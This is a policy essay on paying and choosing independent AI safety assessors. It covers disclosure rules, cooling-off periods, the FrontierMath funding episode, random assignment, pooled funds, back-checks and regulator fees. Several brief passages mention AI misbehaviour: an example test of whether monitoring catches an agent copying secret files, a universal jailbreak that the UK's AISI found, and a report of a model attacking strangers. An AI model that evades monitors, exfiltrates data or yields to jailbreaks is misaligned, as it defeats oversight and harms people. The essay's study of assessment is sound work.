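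But disclosure was a weak remedy for this conflict. Credit analysts inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join. A reader of METR's report can't tell whether one evaluator's hopes affected a judgment that several people made together. METR could have moved the evaluator to other work, but such a small team might have lost much of its expertise.

Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars control only by the company whose system is being assessed. OpenAI could control an assessor that tests Anthropic's models, and Anthropic one that tests OpenAI's. AEF-1 would not forbid this, though it would require disclosure of a competitor's shares in the assessor. That would include Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, from a 2025 investment, if Anthropic still holds it. A rival's influence would usually bias an assessment toward harshness rather than leniency. But if each lab controlled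 the other's assessor, the two could go easy on each other.

This reading of section 2.2 is correct, but the Forum's September letter is stricter. It says embedded assessors should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies," which covers competitors as well. The letter applies only to embedded assessments, and a minority investment like Anthropic's might not count as ownership. Adding the letter's wording and a limit on shareholdings to AEF-1 would largely answer the objection.

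The objection about future access is harder to answer. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an assessor's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. No disclosure standard could, because the lab still decides whom to invite. METR has been open about this pressure, which is a useful warning, but readers still can't tell which sentences METR would have written differently if its access had been secure. Guaranteed access or an outside body that chooses the assessor would address the cause.

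### Cooling-off periods

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubted that disclosing financial relationships would be enough on its own, since outsiders seldom learn "whether negative findings were softened or withheld." They recommended mandatory disclosure along with cooling-off periods, which are fixed times during which someone who has assessed a lab may not go to work for it, and someone who has left a lab may not assess it. Several of the contributors work for assessors, so these rules would apply to their own careers.

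OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the common protocols for its pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. To cover a case like the one at METR, a rule has to apply from the start of job talks. A ban that begins when the assessment ends may delay the move, but the evaluator can still hope for the job while writing the report.

Long bans on assessors joining labs have drawbacks in such a small field. The best evaluators could often earn much more at a lab, and some might never become assessors if they had to rule out a lab job for two years. California, where several leading labs are based, also doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from taking another job. American audit law avoids this problem by restricting the firm instead of the person. An accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked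 on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

AI assessors could adopt a similar rule without much disruption. An evaluator who began job talks with a lab would have to disclose them at once and stop assessing that lab. If the evaluator took the job, a colleague with no ties to the lab would recheck the evaluator's recent work on it, as American credit rating agencies must already do. The rule wouldn't cover evaluators who hope for a job they haven't yet discussed, but it would cover the period when the temptation is strongest and easiest to document.

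### FrontierMath

The best-known disclosure failure in AI testing involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that labs couldn't train their models on them. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed the acknowledgment until January 2025, when critics publicized it and Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians who wrote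 the problems that a lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

Earlier disclosure would have helped the mathematicians most. They could have refused to write problems for OpenAI's benefit, or insisted that other labs get the same access. Readers in December would have known that OpenAI was reporting its score on a test it had paid for and largely seen. If Epoch had known from the start that it would have to name its funder, it might have looked for another one or demanded a written ban on training on the problems, much as the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment turned down conflicts they would have to reveal.

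Disclosure could not have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. That result doesn't prove OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the public model differed from the one tested in December. But the retest gave readers far more information than a funding statement would have about how well the public model did on these problems.

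Epoch responded to the criticism with disclosure and a check. It explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and promised to give future contributors clearer information from the start about funding and who could see their work. When Epoch later added a harder set of problems, also funded by OpenAI, it said publicly which part OpenAI could see.

The check is a set of about 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest it had benefited from the access. But with so few withheld problems, the check can detect only a large advantage. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to roughly 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

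## Random assignment and pooled fees

With disclosure, the lab still chooses and pays its assessor. Two other reforms would take those powers away. Under random assignment, an outside body draws the assessor by lot from a list of qualified teams. Under a fee pool, several labs pay into a fund, and an independent body uses the money to pay assessors. A regulator or a group of labs could adopt either reform without the other.

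Random assignment and pooled fees target different terms in the inequality for when softening a report is profitable. Random assignment removes any added chance of keeping the client, because a lenient report can't improve the assessor's odds in a lottery for the lab's next model. A fee pool is aimed at the future rent from that client, since the money no longer comes from the lab. But an assessor paid by the pool still profits whenever the lab picks it, so the pool removes that rent only if the lab can no longer choose its assessor. Random assignment without a pool leaves a smaller gap, because the assessor would still have to bill the lab, which could haggle, pay late or offer something extra for a more lenient draft.

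Neither reform affects an assessor's other business with a lab. The assessor in the earlier example had ten equal clients, one of which also bought $3 million of training data a year. If a fund assigned and paid for all ten assessments, candor toward that client would still risk about $1.02 million of profit on data sales, compared with $11.37 million of future rent from the fund. The break-even would fall only from 13% to 9%, so a fund also needs a ban on side sales.

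### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the two reforms comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. After farmers there went to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Regulators, auditors and plants all said that the audit system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. These problems existed despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every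 two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

Working with the state's pollution board, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need this kind of audit. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

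| | Ordinary audits | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | Fixed at 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

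The researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors, to test the old system's accuracy. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the back-checks fell. An invented reading in that range shows a plant complying without being low enough to raise suspicion.

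Across all pollutants, ordinary audits overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. The clearest reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard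 deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction in pollution. They were also the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than 50% above the limit. An honest AI assessment may similarly change little if the lab faces no penalty for a bad result.

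### Why the parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement.

When pay for accuracy began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Recent back-checks also seemed to make auditors more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those too. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, since audit firms that earned it at some plants still reported differently at others.

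These measures probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If the plant chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

Gujarat later adopted only some of the package. The pollution board approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's consent. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie, which had supported the study, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that on-site back-checks were still missing that year. Officials were reviewing the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held up the back-checks. The pollution boards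 of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept their existing rules.

The experiment doesn't show whether random assignment and fixed fees keep auditors honest without back-checks, in which someone else repeats their measurements. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The people running a fund for AI assessments would be tempted to drop back-checks, because they cost money every year and embarrass the people they catch.

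### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy's reform is better evidence on random assignment alone, because it changed how towns got their auditors without adding back-checks or pay for accuracy. Mayors could choose their towns' auditors until a 2011 austerity package replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, so some towns switched earlier than others.

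Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this timing to compare changes in the finances of towns that had switched with changes in those that had not. The comparison assumes that both groups' finances would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns under the new system ran better surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement lasted, and it came from a sizeable increase in the towns' capacity to raise taxes.

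The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture before the reform, as one would expect if mayors' power over appointments had made auditors lenient. But the effects also grew with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between bias and information, since a lottery removes a town's friendly auditor but may assign one who knows less. AI labs would have a similar complaint if a lottery replaced a team that had spent a year learning their systems.

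The Italian study measures what towns did with their money, whereas the Gujarat back-checks show directly whether auditors told the truth. Better finances suggest that independent auditors were stricter, but don't show how much their predecessors had left out. The Italian results are still encouraging because they come from a national policy that lasted longer than any experiment.

### The Franken amendment

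The United States considered a similar reform for credit ratings after the 2008 crisis. Senator Al Franken proposed it as an amendment to the financial reform bill that the Senate passed in May 2010. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* reprints the text, which covered structured products such as mortgage securities. The amendment would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board made up mostly of investors' representatives. A bank seeking a first rating for a new security would have had to apply to the board, which would have chosen the agency.

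The board could have chosen agencies by lottery or in rotation, and could have given more work to those with better records. It would not have been allowed to consider the bank's preference. An agency could have refused an assignment if it explained why in writing.

Under Franken's plan, the bank would no longer have chosen the first agency, but it would still have paid that agency a "reasonable fee." It could also have bought further ratings from agencies of its own choice, so a bank unhappy with the first rating could have shopped for a better one and advertised it.

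Congress passed a weaker version in the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC had to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate," which allowed it to decide that no system was necessary, or to put off deciding. If it created one, it had to use Franken's design unless it found a better one.

The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared an assignment system with other ways of paying agencies and with changes to Rule 17g-5, which was meant to encourage unsolicited ratings. It recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the SEC's staff wanted more research before deciding how to proceed. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never followed it with an assignment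 rule. The House of Representatives' *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, a 2022 discussion draft, revived the idea of an assignment board and extended it to ratings of companies.

The SEC's staff doubted that Franken's system would achieve much. Issuers could have kept shopping for favorable ratings by buying extra ones, and some agencies might not have joined. The market might also have changed little, because S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products. A lottery among so few large agencies would often have picked one that the bank would have hired anyway.

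Random assignment can also weaken the reward for good work, because a careful agency may get no more business than a careless one. This is a fair criticism of a pure lottery, but the old system often rewarded leniency instead of accuracy. To address the problem, Franken's text required the board to evaluate agencies every year, partly by how the securities they rated had performed. An AI fund would have few outcomes to judge by, so it would have to rely more on back-checks.

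Other critics worried about giving one body so much power. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) relayed the objection that politicians might press an assigning body over ratings they disliked. Congress had also asked the SEC whether investors might treat assigned ratings as government-backed. Franken's text required a disclaimer on every assigned rating, but investors might have ignored it.

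A published lottery limits this power because the board can't choose a particular agency for a particular deal. But the board would still decide which agencies qualified and how much their records counted, so a politician or a bank could try to influence those decisions instead.

### A fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a fee pool in AI. The leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, for example 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications, and rotate assessors who worked with a single company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would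 face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at each of the top companies. Those figures are already out of date. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. If all of that counted as spending on general-purpose AI, Alphabet would owe about $90 million.

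Capital spending is an awkward basis for labs' contributions because some labs rent much of their computing power. A lab that rented all of it would owe almost nothing, while the cloud company that built the data centers would owe a great deal. It would be fairer to charge labs based on the computing power they use, whether they rent or own it.

The labs can probably afford such a fund. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded assessment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, more than twice what Alphabet would owe under the formula. It is less clear whether labs would pay for assessments they didn't control.

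The labs' Frontier Model Forum set up a smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran it independently at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it to provide the initial money for the pool they propose. But the AI Safety Fund makes research grants, which is very different from appointing an assessor to examine a particular lab. A researcher with a grant may still need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model.

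Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, business customers, regulators or an industry-wide levy paying for assessments, and argue that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work, and call for research instead.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3. An assessor can earn the top grade for independence from the lab only if someone else appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade whether the assessor's AI tools share components with the system under test and whether the lab could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a fund-paid assessor who relied on records that the lab could rewrite would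 score no better overall than a lab-paid assessor using the same records.

### An assignment system for five labs and eight assessors

Suppose five labs each need a team to test whether their monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to copy secret files. The fund has eight assessors on its list:

| Assessor | Skilled at testing monitors? | Has security clearance? | Can't assess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
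| A | Yes | Yes | No exclusions |
| B | Yes | Yes | Lab 1, which buys its training data |
| C | Yes | Yes | Lab 2, which is discussing a job with its lead researcher |
| D | Yes | Yes | Labs 1 and 3, which buy its software |
| E | Yes | Yes | Lab 1, which owns some of its shares, and Lab 4, which recently employed its director |
| F | Yes | Not yet | No exclusions |
| G | No, specializes in biology | Yes | No exclusions |
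| H | No, specializes in biology | Yes | No exclusions |

Only assessors A to E can do the work now. If each leads one assessment at a time, there are 120 ways to match them with the five labs, but conflicts of interest rule out all but 25. The fund's software picks one of the 25 at random. The fund publishes the list of exclusions before the draw so that nobody can change it afterward to get a different result.

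The draw is fairly unpredictable for most of the labs, but Lab 1 knows it will get either A (a 44% chance) or C (56%). It could remove C by opening job talks with one of C's researchers, leaving only A. Conflict exclusions can therefore let a lab block an assessor it fears. To prevent this, the fund could ban new deals and job talks between labs and listed assessors for several months before a draw. If a conflict involved only one researcher, that person could step aside while the rest of the team stayed eligible.

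The assessor would then serve for two years, and the fund would exclude it from that lab's next draw. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than one year where a new auditor has a lot to learn.

The fund should set the scope of the test after consulting the lab and the assessor. Otherwise the lab could accept a randomly chosen team and then negotiate to have the worrying questions removed. The fund would also set the fee. At $3 million per assessment, plus 20% for back-checks and $2 million a year for the fund's own staff, five assessments a year would cost $20 million. If the labs paid equally, each would pay $4 million, well below the contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggested.

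### How back-checks would work

Suppose the lead team runs 50 tests and deposits its records and scores with the fund. The fund then picks ten of the tests at random, and another team repeats them without seeing the first team's scores. If the lead team softened five of its 50 results, there is a 69% chance that the ten include at least one of them. That is above the 45% break-even for the earlier assessor that depended on one lab for 60% of its revenue, so softening five results would be a bad bet even for that assessor, as long as the second team recognized the discrepancy.

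An assessor who softened a single result would face only a 20% chance of having that test repeated. Since one important result can change a report's conclusion, the fund should always repeat the most important tests and choose the rest at random. The lab would also have to keep the tested versions of its model and monitor available, because a different result on a newer version wouldn't show that the original result was wrong.

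The second team could miss the same problems as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for two reviewers whose mistakes are related. If each misses a problem 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, perhaps because both use the same AI model to search the records, that rises to about 20%. The back-check team should therefore use different tools from the first team where it can.

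Gujarat's pay for accuracy would be harder to copy. AI test results can vary from one run to the next, and a bonus for matching the back-check could encourage each team to guess what the other would report. It would be safer for the fund to compare scores over several assessments and give fewer assignments to teams that were repeatedly milder than the back-checks. Teams whose scores differed in both directions would not lose assignments.

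### Where the system would strain

The first problem is the shortage of assessors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. In the example, all five available teams are already leading assessments, so they would also have to do the back-checks. They could be reluctant to criticize each other, since a team they check might later check them. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks never competed for the audits they were checking.

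Getting F a security clearance would give Lab 1 a third possible assessor and free one team in each round to do back-checks. Public institutes could also do some of this work. If there were still too few teams, labs could continue to choose their lead assessors while the fund randomly assigned only the back-checkers, which would need far fewer people. Lead assessors would still have a motive to soften their findings, but the softening would be more likely to be discovered.

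The second problem is that labs would still control access to their models. A lab couldn't punish a candid assessor by withholding the next invitation, because the fund would make the assignments, but the lab could still answer questions slowly or refuse to let a researcher onto its premises. The fund could ask every lab for a standard set of models, records and interviews, and publish what each one failed to provide. But without a law or a binding contract, it couldn't make a lab provide them or stop one from leaving after a harsh report. Advance payments of only a few million dollars wouldn't deter a large lab from leaving.

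The most serious danger is that the labs could control the fund. If they held a majority on its board, they could jointly remove a strict assessor from the list. An assessor that worked only for the fund would have one customer instead of five, so removal would end all its revenue. Under that threat, softening its findings would be profitable however likely discovery was. A lab-controlled fund could therefore be worse than ordinary issuer-pays, where an assessor that offends one lab can still work for its rivals.

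The labs have a reasonable claim to some board seats, since they would be paying and know how their systems work. But they shouldn't vote on which assessors qualify, what the tests cover or how the fund settles disputes. Franken's text gave investors a majority and reserved at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. An AI fund could similarly give the majority to business customers, insurers and representatives of the public. Franken's text also required board members to immediately disclose job talks with an agency, issuer or investor and withdraw from decisions about that party. An AI fund could copy this rule.

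These rules would have to be in place before the labs provided the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and supply the first funds. That would be the quickest way to start, but it would also let the labs influence the choice of the first directors and the wording of the rules. An outside group could reduce that risk by drafting the rules and appointing the first board. Each lab would then decide only whether to join.

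## Payment through regulators, public testing bodies and insurers

A lab can't opt out of a regulator's oversight after a harsh report, as it could leave a voluntary fund. A legislature can also make labs pay for assessments that someone else controls. Anthropic has asked for something close to this. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, quotes the company's June 2026 proposal for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

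### Drug companies' fees to the FDA

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their own products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a new drug (about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 if the application includes clinical data) and yearly fees for drugs already on the market. These fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

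This differs from issuer-pays because the company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't go to a more lenient agency for US approval.

The companies wanted faster decisions in return for the fees they paid. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline is now usually ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one, with two more months for entirely new drugs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

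The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The interval is wide because companies withdraw few drugs.

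Clark Nardinelli and colleagues at the FDA replied that the study's data contained errors, and that the link was not statistically significant after correcting them. Carpenter's group accepted some corrections but defended the finding. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

However, the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons barely changed, from 3.1% of those approved in the seven years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. So the fees were probably good for patients overall, even if the deadlines did some harm.

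The harm, if real, also doesn't look like favoritism toward the companies that pay the fees. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, and it collects the same fee either way. More likely, reviewers ran out of time. An AI regulator would face a worse version of this problem, since labs release new models every few weeks and may change them during the review. A law that sets a review deadline should restart the clock whenever the lab substantially changes its model.

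### Fees that companies renegotiate and fees that the law fixes

Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current program expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry's trade groups. If Congress let the program lapse, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. One company can't threaten the FDA with a lapse, but the industry as a whole can bargain with its regulator at each renewal.

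The levy that funds the US audit oversight board leaves much less room for bargaining. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act divides most of the cost among listed companies in proportion to their market value, and a company that doesn't pay its share can't get a clean opinion from its auditor. The levy also has no expiry date. Such a levy can protect the board from the companies that pay it, but the board is still exposed to political pressure because the SEC approves its budget each year and appoints its members.

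A law signed in January 2019 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the nuclear industry. The commission charges each operating reactor a yearly fee of more than $5 million and bills applicants by the hour, at $318 in fiscal 2025. An hourly fee rewards the commission for asking more questions, so applicants complain that reviews are slow and expensive. Congress cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping its hourly fees. The commission may therefore have to finish a difficult review without pay, which gives it a reason to stop asking questions.

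For AI, the number of companies paying matters as much as the type of fee. Thousands of companies pay the audit levy, and they rarely agree on what they want from it. Five or six labs would pay nearly all of an AI levy and could easily bargain as a group. The law should set each lab's share by formula and let the total rise with the cost of the work. The legislature should set any performance goals rather than leaving them to negotiation with the labs.

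Illinois's new AI safety law lets a state agency charge the largest developers a pro rata fee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the fee covers only the agency's administrative costs, and each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor. The state could have used the same fee to pay the auditors too.

### Public testing bodies

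Taxpayers can also pay for the testing directly. The UK's AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024.

Neither body loses income when it displeases a lab, but both rely on labs for access. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI had no duty to act on the finding. It said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version before launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's finding therefore applied to an earlier set of safeguards, and the public had only OpenAI's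 assurance, based on its own outside testers, about the released version.

AISI needed a legal right to test the final version and enough time to do it, and more money wouldn't have provided either. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a government review process for new frontier models, but that process is also voluntary.

Public testers have their own conflicts of interest, because the governments that fund them want AI companies to invest. In February 2025 the British government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. That July the technology department, which runs AISI, signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered investment in the UK. A minister seeking investment from a lab may not welcome a report that the lab's model attacked strangers.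 But AISI published such a report about Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests that the pressure has limits.

The American body has a more openly mixed role. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which may make it awkward for the body to criticize the industry at home.

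Its leadership also depends on politics. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was reportedly about to become its director in April 2026 until the department decided against him during the hiring process. Transformer reported that the job would go to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Political pressure could also make a public tester too harsh. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, while other agencies went on using its models. If that government then published a damaging assessment of Anthropic, readers would wonder whether the dispute had influenced it. A public tester would face less pressure to be too harsh or too lenient if its director had a fixed term, its budget was set for several years and it could publish without a minister's approval.

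Public bodies are also expensive for what they can cover. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues conclude that public bodies are suited to designing tests that need classified information or a high level of independence. But a government that did everything itself would do little to help outside assessors grow. They also describe an intermediate option, in which the public body hires private specialists to work with it. The specialists then depend on the government rather than the lab for their fees.

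The EU is trying a form of payment through a regulator. In 2025 its AI Office offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines since August 2026. On paper, this is the strongest arrangement anywhere for assessors who need neither a lab's money nor its invitation, but it has barely begun.

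### Licensed private verifiers

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed regulatory markets, a compromise between public and private assessment. She first set out the idea for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could take away their licenses.

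The plan is attractive because the expertise in this field is outside government, but the company still chooses and pays its regulator. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the AI law think tank LawAI, argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. Hadfield answers that the government would catch lenient regulators and revoke their licenses. To do that, the government would need to be able to tell which regulators are lenient, which would require back-checks much like those in Gujarat.

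Europe's experience with medical devices shows how licensing can fail. Makers of riskier devices choose and pay a private "notified body" that a government has approved. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a Paris appeals court held TÜV negligent in 2021. Nobody showed that TÜV was protecting its fees, but its license did not ensure adequate inspections. The EU has since required unannounced visits.

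Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and sponsored California's bill, accepts part of the criticism. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms, and that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. This concession is significant because frontier assessment is mostly about catastrophic risks.

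The certificate's value to the lab also matters. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have helped a certified developer in court by creating a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A lab would have wanted the certificate even if nobody believed it, much as banks wanted AAA ratings because regulations relied on them. The final law dropped the presumption, and an audit under its standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

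Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. Its law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is only studying the model, under a law that FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists as approved in April.

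### What the laws require of assessors

Few of the new laws make labs hire an outside assessor, and those that do let the lab choose:

| Law | Must labs hire an outside assessor? | Who pays | Independence rules | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405) | No | The lab may, but not according to the result | Bans on auditing one's own work and on job talks during an audit | SB 53 in force; criteria for verifiers due by 2028; auditor registry by 2029 |
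| New York (RAISE Act) | No | No required audit to pay for | None for auditors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, every year | The lab may, but not according to the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Audits begin 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | Usually the lab | Evaluators must be external, independent and qualified | In use since 2025 |
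| US FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Usually the lab | A licensing system for verifiers | Introduced in July 2026; not passed |

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the legislature removed the clause. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's bill lost a similar clause during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules. Both states require labs to describe how they use outside assessors, but a lab could comply by describing very little.

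California's two laws of September 2026 regulate the auditors instead. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from seeking or discussing a job with the client while they work on its audit. This goes further than AEF-1, whose checklist asks only about simultaneous employment. Under the California rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment. The law also bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have kept auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit.

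The rules cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they probably don't apply to an ordinary test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from the independence rules. Under both laws, reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

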